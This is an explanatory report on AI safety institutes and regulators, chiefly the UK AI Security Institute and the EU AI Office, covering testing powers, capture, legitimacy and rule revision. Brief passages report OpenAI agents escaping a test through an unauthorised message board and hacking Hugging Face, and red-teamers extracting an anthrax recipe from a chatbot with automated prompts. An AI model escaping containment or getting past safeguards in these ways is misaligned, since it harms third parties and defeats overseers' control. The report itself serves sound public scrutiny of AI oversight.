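# Standing expert bodies for regulating AI: how they work, how they are captured and what makes them legitimate

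## What a standing expert body for AI is

A standing expert body is a permanent public body of specialists that advises on rules, writes them, enforces them or does the testing they rely on. Central banks and medicines agencies are old examples. Such a body stays in place from one problem to the next, unlike a commission of inquiry, which reports once and dissolves.

In AI, such bodies are only a few years old. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and within a year *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institution of roughly this kind. The British, American and Japanese institutes were technical offices inside government that dealt almost only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business,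 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of powers to obtain models for testing and to halt a release.

### Four levels of power

If a new AI model gives reliable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, a public body's options depend on which of four powers it holds.

1. The power to advise. The body tells ministers how serious it thinks the danger is, and ministers act on the advice or leave it.
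2. The power to test. The body runs the model itself and need not take the company's word for what it can do.
3. The power to write rules. The body lays down, in binding form, which safeguards a model with this ability must have before a company may release it.
4. The power to enforce. The body inspects the company, fines it or keeps the model off the market.

A regulator is a body with legal power to make or enforce binding rules. An institute that only tests AI models is not a regulator, however good its tests, because advice and test results are not binding. A body can also have some powers and lack others. It may enforce rules that a parliament wrote in full detail, or have the skill to test every model but see only those that companies choose to hand over. In the United States, one agency holds several powers over car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes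 cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute), part of the Cabinet Office, advises and tests but is not a regulator. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, also works at the level of testing. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements and helps industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the centre's current name. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, reaches the level of enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as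 Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The scientific panel of independent experts that assists the Office can only advise it and raise alerts.

A country can acquire stronger powers over AI without giving them to its expert body. In October 2026 the British government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions if they refused. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that Parliament would have about a day to scrutinise the clause. According to Smith, the government would have discretion over the powers and politicians would control the sanctions. An expert regulator would make those decisions itself.

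### Frontier models and pre-deployment evaluation

These bodies are most concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Generality matters as much as capability because nobody, including the company that built the model, can list all of a general-purpose model's uses in advance. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, a large language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and in doing so learns to translate, write software and answer questions about chemistry.

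*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model by its potential danger instead of its rank. Such a model is a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control. The definition uses "could" because a rule about testing has to apply before anyone knows what the test will find. It leaves out narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, on the ground that more targeted laws suit them better.

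The line is hard to draw in practice. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the amount of computing power used to train a model, which a regulator can measure beforehand. They acknowledged that better data or algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing power, and that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before release. One reason to test this early is that some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall the model after that. Even when a company keeps the weights private, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a widely used model's safeguards are hard to make reliable.

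A typical evaluation starts when the developer gives testers access to a model that it has not yet released. The testers then look for several different things. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding document, set four priorities:

- abilities that would help a malicious user, for instance in cybercrime or in biology and chemistry;
- effects on society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to trust in institutions;
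- the strength of the safeguards, including how well the developer protects the weights from theft;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself without help.

Tests of ability check whether a model can give useful help with a weapon at all, while tests of safeguards check whether a determined person can get that help from the version the public will use. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a safeguard test in London. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials with a step-by-step recipe.

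A result like that is much more informative than a clean one, because testers who find nothing may have missed the approach that would have worked. The founding document calls this the "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. For the same reason, the UK government wrote that the institute would not designate any system as safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Testing also has to continue after release, because users attach new tools to a model, its abilities grow, and the earlier assessment goes out of date. The US centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI therefore cover assessments both before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

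Measuring a model's risks also doesn't determine what to do about them. Someone has to set a risk threshold, the level of danger above which a company may not release a model or must change it. Testers can report how much a model raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen, but whether that increase is too much, given the model's other uses, is a value judgement that testers have no special authority to make.

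### Why a legislature delegates

A legislature could try to settle all of this by statute, but it usually delegates defined decisions to another body. The three standard reasons for delegating do not all justify the same kind of body.

Rules about AI go out of date quickly, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted processes that could revise safety standards rapidly and let many parties take part. A number in a statute stays there until the legislature finds time to change it. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission began to enforce its rules for general-purpose models two years later, on the timetable reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies released several generations of models in between. A specialist body can revise a technical annex in weeks if its founding law permits it.

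Companies also know more than lawmakers. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems happened inside the leading companies, where no outsider could verify the results. A parliamentary committee can summon a chief executive, but it will mostly hear answers to the questions it knew to ask, while specialists know which logs to request. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. Some tests that bear on national security draw on very sensitive information that companies can't access, so only governments can run them.

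The remaining reason is that ministers face short-term pressure. The gains from a release (investment, jobs, a popular product) arrive within a minister's time in office, while any harm may arrive under a successor. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) combines plans for serious incidents involving autonomous AI with hopes for "good growth and reindustrialisation". Short-term pressure is also the usual argument for an independent central bank, whose governors can raise interest rates before an election because they are not standing in it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists made a similar case for the US centre, telling the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public's interest.

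The gap in knowledge is enough to justify a body that tests and advises. The fact that rules go out of date justifies letting a body write the technical detail. Only the worry about ministers' short horizons justifies taking a decision out of their hands, and it is the most contestable of the three arguments, because voters cannot remove a body that is protected from ministerial pressure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". That view is compatible with a much stronger technical body than Britain has. The legislature would set the aim and the acceptable risk, and the specialists would work out what these require of a particular model.

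### Closeness, dependence and capture

Whatever its powers, such a body meets the same difficulty. It needs closeness to companies to learn what they know, and closeness breeds dependence.

A car safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it into a wall without asking anybody. An unreleased AI model exists only on its developer's computers, so testers need the developer's permission or a law that overrides it. The UK institute has no such law behind it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the goodwill of the leading companies. Even if nobody threatens it, a body in that position has to consider, while writing up its findings on one model, that the company could be slower to share the next.

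Legal powers remove part of this dependence. The EU AI Office can insist on seeing a model, but access does not guarantee understanding, and the engineers who built the model still know best where to look. Many of the people qualified to inspect models have worked for the companies that build them. According to The Star, alumni of OpenAI and Google staff the UK institute. Its chief technology officer in May 2026, Jade Leung, was at OpenAI when she worked with Anderljung and colleagues on their proposals for regulating frontier models. Such a career is no reason to doubt a person's judgement, but it does show how few people have the relevant expertise. A ban on hiring from industry would therefore leave a body independent but without the knowledge it needs. Araujo and colleagues reported the same tension in 2024, when critics said that the early institutes' closeness to industry, though productive,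 might affect their impartiality.

Dependence makes capture easier, but it is not capture. As a working definition, a regulator is captured when a particular interest deliberately steers it away from the public interest. A regulator that agrees with a company because the company is right is not captured, since it has not moved away from the public interest. One that makes an honest mistake in a company's favour has moved away, but it is not captured either, because nobody steered it. The interest need not be commercial, since a campaigning group or the government of the day can also press a body to serve its own ends. Strictly, the definition covers only regulators, but the same steering can distort the work of a testing institute, which makes no rules, by leading it to delay, reword or leave out findings.

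Concern about the capture of AI regulators predates most of their powers. SCL, a British society for technology law, reported that in 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as a few firms raced to dominate the market. Scholars disagree about how capture works and how to prove it, and the definition here is meant to be usable whichever of them is right.

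### Legitimacy, deserved and perceived

People could still ask why they should obey a body that had escaped capture. Legitimacy is a body's right to have people accept its decisions, including the people who lose by them. The usual account of where legitimacy comes from is the work of two political scientists who study the European Union. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes input legitimacy, which depends on whose views enter a decision, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the results serve the people who live with them. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between and depends on whether the body works in the open, gives reasons and answers to somebody.

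For an AI regulator, input legitimacy depends on who gets a hearing when it sets a risk threshold, and whether they include the people who would bear the harm. Process legitimacy includes published methods, declared interests and a company's chance to appeal. Output legitimacy depends on preventing disasters without keeping useful models off the market for no good reason.

Schmidt argued that input and output can make up for each other to some degree, so people may tolerate rulers they did not choose if the results are good. Good process, however, earns little credit, while incompetence, bias or corruption casts doubt on everything else. Nobody elects the members of an expert body on AI, so it relies on output for its legitimacy, but its output is hard to see. A central bank gets an inflation figure every month. When a year passes without an AI catastrophe, the regulator may have prevented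 one, or there may have been none to prevent. Process therefore matters more to its legitimacy than it does in most fields.

All of this bears on deserved legitimacy, which is whether a body has the right to be accepted. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right. A survey can measure this belief but cannot show whether it is correct. Suppose a regulator finds, through sound tests and a fair procedure, that a new model would help an amateur make a nerve agent, and orders the company not to release it. The regulator cannot publish its evidence without revealing how to make the agent. The public sees an unexplained order against a product it was looking forward to, while the company says the model is safe, so people do not accept the regulator even though it deserves acceptance.

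## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has money, expert staff and three years of testing experience, but it cannot order an AI company to do anything. This makes it a good case for studying what a standing expert body can achieve through cooperation alone.

### From safety to security

The institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. The taskforce had £100 million in funding and was chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Sunak announced the permanent body that November, at the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers agreed on testing new models. The government gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on their safety, and sharing what it learned with other governments, companies and academics. Its founding document covered concerns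 about weapons, loss of control, upheaval in the labour market and the concentration of "unaccountable power" in a few hands.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyber-attacks, and that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, where a system treats some groups of people worse than others, for instance when it ranks job applicants. This narrowed the institute's work, because bias had been among its founding priorities.

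The rest of the remit changed less than the new name suggests. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) explains that the government's definition of AI safety includes accidental as well as deliberate harm. "Security" suggests an attacker, but the AI Security Institute still studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether people can control the ones that don't, and whether a system could copy itself or manipulate people. These dangers can arise without an attack. In a statement to the UK Parliament on the institute's role, a minister also said that some risks involve no malicious user, and that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed.

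### Money, staff and a change of department

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion and can give more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it pays less than AI companies do, but they judge that it has recruited well.

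The November 2026 Budget set aside another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Nobody outside government can tell how much of that money is for the institute.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among other departments and move responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute's GOV.UK page shows this change, but its own website is out of date and still places it in the science department.

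The move put the testers closer to both the prime minister and the people whose job is to promote AI. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service at the same time, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is responsible for realising AI's opportunities for growth. Some people now work on both sides, including Jade Leung, who in September became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser in a single appointment, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This may help test results reach the people who make policy, but findings that are bad for growth now go to a department that has promised it. Because no statute protects the institute, a prime minister can also move it again or shrink it without asking Parliament.

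### One evaluation, step by step

In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, and published an account of the testing. The model is now far behind the leading models, but the exercise is still a useful guide to how voluntary testing works.

Testing begins with an agreement, because no law obliges the company to hand anything over. The two sides have to settle which version of the model the testers will see, for how long, whether its safeguards will be on, and what the testers may publish. In this case, Anthropic gave both institutes access before it released the model on 22 October 2024.

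The testers then examined four things: help with biology that could contribute to a weapon, skill at hacking, the ability to write software and do AI research, and the strength of the safeguards. The UK institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, a free software framework that it wrote. Each test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them (sometimes with tools, such as a command line) and a scorer that marks the results. In a hacking test, for example, the model might have to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden string of characters, which the scorer can check automatically. Testers repeat the tasks, because a model that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth, and they compare the scores with those of earlier models and sometimes of human experts. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes now use Inspect too, which makes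 it easier for one country's testers to check another's work.

The institute gives companies its findings while they can still act on them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in comments reported by Computer Weekly that the purpose was to find vulnerabilities with developers and fix them before a system is widely used. The institute also briefs British and allied policymakers. Companies have reason to value the testing, since skilled attackers report what they find and charge nothing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

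The public learns less, and learns it later. The two institutes published their account of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November, four weeks after the model went on sale. In most cases, the American testers had got past the built-in safeguards with tricks already available online, as researchers had done with other companies' models. Early users could not have learned this from the institutes. The UK institute also publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on its tests to describe how AI abilities and safeguards are changing. It helps readers follow the field, but it is a poor guide to whether a company was right to release a particular model.

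### When the institute and a company disagree

Suppose the institute's testers find that a new model gives a beginner real help with a pathogen, but the company concludes from its own tests that the danger is small and keeps its launch date. The institute can argue its case, but the company makes the final decision. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company assessments differ.

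The institute would have two ways to put more pressure on the company. It could go to ministers, who can telephone the chief executive but have no power to halt the release. It could also publish its finding, which would embarrass the company and warn the public. But attackers might learn where to look from a precise warning, and the company could easily dismiss a vague one. Either way, the institute would need the company's permission to test its next model.

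The dozens of vulnerabilities are good evidence that cooperation works when a company can fix the problem cheaply, since a company that learns of a flaw in its safeguards usually wants to fix it. The vulnerabilities are much weaker evidence about disputes in which the remedy is to delay a launch by three months or cancel it. A voluntary arrangement gives neither side much reason to create a public record of such disputes, so the institute's influence in them is largely unknown.

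The inspection clause that the government tabled in October 2026 would let it see and test systems without the company's consent. The clause would do much less to help the government stop a release. Even after proving its case, the government would still need a power to do that, and a month later the committee listed that power as missing.

### The loss of access in September 2026

The institute suffered its most serious loss of access so far in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, according to a Politico report of 24 September described by Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to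 secure American systems first, and justified the policy by saying "because they're American companies".

Anthropic seems to have complied. It had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only certain US organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model within a month that Anthropic had not submitted. Whether OpenAI also complied is less clear, because it declined to comment.

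The administration then changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report.

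The interruption of a couple of weeks mattered because the institute's main task is to test models before release, and at least three models went on sale during or just before it. The institute could still test them afterwards, but the companies would not have received any warning before customers had access.

The episode also exposes a weakness in the usual remedy, which is to give Britain a legal power to obtain models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would put real pressure on companies, because they want British customers, but in September it would have left Anthropic with Britain demanding the model and Washington asking it to refuse. The company might have obeyed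 Washington and launched late in Britain, or not launched there at all. A statute would therefore protect the institute well against a company that stopped cooperating, but less well against a foreign government.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that the institute should rely less on privileged access and do more work that needs nobody's permission, such as researching how to verify claims about AI systems and supporting British firms that check them. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not replace early testing, because a government cannot learn what an unreleased model can do from research on verification.

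### What Parliament asked for

By then several parliamentary committees were already pressing the government. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after this. The government was still undecided on 23 September, when Narayan (2026) wrote to a different committee that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

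*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, focused on the people whom AI systems affect. The committee, whose members come from both Houses, examined discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy when nobody can establish what caused the harm. It called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Such a body would have a much larger job than testing frontier models. For example, it would have to deal with an ordinary recruitment program that rejects women, which poses no threat to national security and which the institute has had no reason to examine since it gave up its work on bias.

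The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier AI. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees about the safety concerns that led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished by hearing from the institute and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It published its report on 18 November.

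Of the ten gaps in that report, the ones on access, verification and the power to stop a release describe the institute's position most directly, and they depend on each other. Access lets the government examine a model but not prevent its release. Ministers with the power to stop a release would have to rely on the company's own figures, or on rumour, if they had no access. Independent verification connects the two, because somebody other than the company has to confirm a safety claim before anyone can fairly act on it. The institute currently does some of this verification, for the models that companies show it.

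Another gap concerns what companies do with a model before they release it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found too few controls on training, containment and internal use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did their damage during a test, and a company can use an unreleased model for months to write its software and run its experiments. A check just before public launch comes too late for dangers that arise in this period, so filling the other gaps would still leave much of the problem unsolved.

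The remaining gaps concern who carries the risk and who hears about it. The committee found no definition of acceptable harm (a question about values that testers cannot settle), no duty on developers to produce safety evidence before release or to report incidents, and weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. It also wanted better routes to compensation and more protection for whistleblowers. It suggested five approaches that would work together:

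- targeted laws and regulation for known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies;
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to do harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

In the summary of its report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that "AISI is not a regulator", but it did not assign the missing powers to the institute or to a new body. It also wrote that the institute's work so far had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that the country must protect and strengthen both. That is difficult because a power to compel may damage voluntary cooperation, and a second expert body would compete with the institute for talent.

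### Should the tester also be the regulator?

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, proposes making the AI Security Institute an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. Its job would be to improve the science of evaluation, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers. The paper opposes making the institute a regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants it to be a regulator with authority to set safety standards for frontier models, oversee the companies and enforce the rules.

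ControlAI adds that the government has already promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. Keeping that promise would not settle the argument, because a statutory body is any body that an act of Parliament creates or recognises. The act might let the body fine companies, or only protect its budget and name. The Tony Blair Institute's independent tester could be a statutory body too.

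The main argument for separating research from enforcement is that companies are likely to be more candid with researchers who cannot punish them. The AI Security Institute says that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, which goes well beyond the use of a finished model. An engineer may tell a visiting researcher that a safeguard fails one time in fifty, because the researcher might help to fix it, but would probably call a lawyer first if the visitor could impose a fine. American aviation has dealt with this problem for decades by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, rather than to the regulator that can suspend their licences. Separation also protects the quality of the science, because a regulator that has approved a model has an interest in believing that the approval was right.

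The main argument against a separate regulator is the shortage of specialists. Few people can judge an evaluation of a frontier model, and those who can have better-paid offers. A separate regulator could not rely on the institute's reports alone, because a company contesting a decision would attack the test itself, and the regulator would need staff who could defend it. Britain would then be recruiting two teams from a pool that barely supplies one. Separation would also cause delays. Testers often have only a short period before a launch, and the time a second body spends catching up would leave the company less time to fix any fault.

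Separating the institute from the regulator will work only if there is a rule about which findings the institute passes on. If it passes on everything, companies will soon be as guarded with it as they would be with a merged body, but if it passes on nothing, the regulator will have to repeat the tests or rely on the companies. One option is for the regulator to order formal tests, which the institute's staff would carry out and whose results would count as evidence, while research visits and informal discussions would stay confidential unless they revealed an immediate danger. Britain would then not need a second laboratory. However, companies would have to believe that the same staff could keep the two kinds of information separate, and they may not.

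The events of September weaken the argument from candour but don't defeat it. The institute had no power to punish anybody and was on good terms with the companies, yet it still lost access, so goodwill was evidently not enough. But this doesn't show that the institute itself should hold the stronger powers, because a separate regulator could demand access to a model and ask the institute to test it. On balance, there is good reason to keep all the technical testing in one place, because specialists are scarce, and to have another body issue the fines, so that companies stay candid with the testers. Both sides are guessing about how much less candid companies would be with a regulator. The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little experience to learn from yet.

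### The letter of 29 November

At the end of November 2026 the institute used its power to advise, the weakest of its four powers, and the advice had more visible effect than most of its tests. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help to build their successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham had the letter made public the next day and read from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister.

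According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development as a result. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI systems might one day design stronger successors without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The warning is careful, predicting no date or particular disaster. It concerns work inside the companies, which the institute's pre-release tests cover least.

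Burnham answered with four principles:

1. Control. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Transparency. Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and should report incidents quickly.
3. Independent verification. Outside experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies' laboratories.
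4. AI for good. Developers should aim for the greatest benefit and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The principles on transparency and verification correspond to gaps that the Commons committee had identified twelve days earlier. None of the four principles gives anyone the power to halt a release. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked whether companies would go along with them, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and had gathered from some in the industry that intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company that wants intervention in general may still object to a particular inspector or delay.

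The practical measures were mostly requests and offers. The Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Before the G20 meets in Miami, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Drafting standards would bring it closer to writing rules than testing has, although companies and other governments could still ignore them.

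## Revising the rules as AI changes

Any standard the UK institute drafts for the G20 will fit the AI systems of 2026 better than those of 2028. Every rule about AI has this problem, and lawmakers usually deal with it by deciding in advance how the rule can change. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act uses a numerical threshold to decide which models face the strictest duties, but gives the European Commission a fairly quick way to change it. The Act also provides for a panel of scientists who can point out models that should face these duties but fall below the threshold. The threshold has not changed since legislators chose it in 2023, although both scientists and governments have asked for a new one.

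### One revision from start to finish

A revision has seven stages: a warning sign, evidence, a proposal, consultation, a decision, legal effect and review. One problem is that AI agents sometimes escape from the environments where companies test them. The EU AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, has reached the evidence stage on this problem.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Most warning signs are less obvious. Only a handful of specialists may notice when a score jumps from one model to the next or a safeguard stops working. The EU relies partly on its scientific panel to catch these signs. The panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

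The Office can collect evidence by asking companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). With questions from the panel, it has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model breached containment, whether any of these cases affected the EU, and what the companies have changed as a result. The answers will come from the companies themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

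No proposal has followed yet. If the answers are worrying, the Office might want developers to cut test environments off from the internet and let an outsider confirm it. Somebody would then have to write this as a rule that lawyers can apply, and careless wording could make it ineffective. For example, if the rule covers only "tests", a company can avoid it by describing the same exercise as training.

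One purpose of consultation is to catch such mistakes. An engineer might point out that some tests of hacking need a live network. But consultation is slow. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models, took a year to write. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting through three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission.

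A decision can take legal effect months or years after it is made. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This gives companies time to adapt, but few people will still be using a model released in July 2025 by the time it has to comply.

In the final stage, the Office would have to find out whether the change had worked. It would need an independent count of escapes alongside the number that companies report, because the reported number would also rise if companies became more honest. The independent count would have to start before the new rule took effect.

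### Who can change what

The time all this takes depends mostly on the kind of rule. The EU uses five kinds for AI.

| Kind of rule | Who changes it | Who can block the change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (the AI Act) | Parliament and the Council of member states, on a proposal from the Commission | Either of them, or the Commission by proposing nothing | Eight months for the 2026 amendments, over three years for the original Act |
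| Delegated act (the number that singles out the strictest class of models) | The Commission | Parliament or the Council, by objecting | Drafting time, then usually three to six months |
| Technical standard | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | The national standards bodies that vote on it, or the Commission by withholding recognition | Often several years |
| Code of practice | Independent experts whom the AI Office appoints | The Commission, by finding it inadequate; any company can also decline to sign | A year for the first code |
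| Guidance | The Commission | Nobody directly, though a court can reject the Commission's reading of the law | A few months |

Legislators amended the EU's AI Act in a hurry in 2026 because its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August. The Commission had published draft amendments on 19 November 2025, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) starts from that draft. Parliament approved the package in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the amendments entered into force on 27 July. They postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

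One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. Standards are supposed to be the flexible part of the system, since the Act states a requirement in general terms and engineers fill in the detail and keep it up to date without a vote in Parliament. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, legislators wrote that the delay in preparing standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected.

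The amendments also removed the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to companies that had not signed it. The original Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not. The Commission still judges whether a code is adequate, and a separate provision still lets it write common rules if it finds that the code is not. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but it can choose how to show that it does.

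Guidance is the easiest kind of rule to change. The Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, about two months after it finished consulting on them. It wanted to respond to companies' complaints about the burden of the Act and give them more clarity, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Guidance doesn't create duties, but it can affect who has them. For instance, the guidelines explain who counts as the provider of a model, which can determine whether a firm that modifies somebody else's model has any duties.

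Rules that are easier to change generally bind companies less. Delegated acts are the exception, because they have the same force as the statute, but the European Commission can adopt them on its own as long as neither Parliament nor the Council objects. They should therefore be the binding European rules most likely to keep up with AI.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", including testing the models for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since abilities are hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one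 multiplication). A company whose model exceeds this threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

Under the same article, the Commission "shall" amend this figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty as well as a power to do so. It drafts a delegated act, consults experts from the member states and then adopts the act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both announce early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

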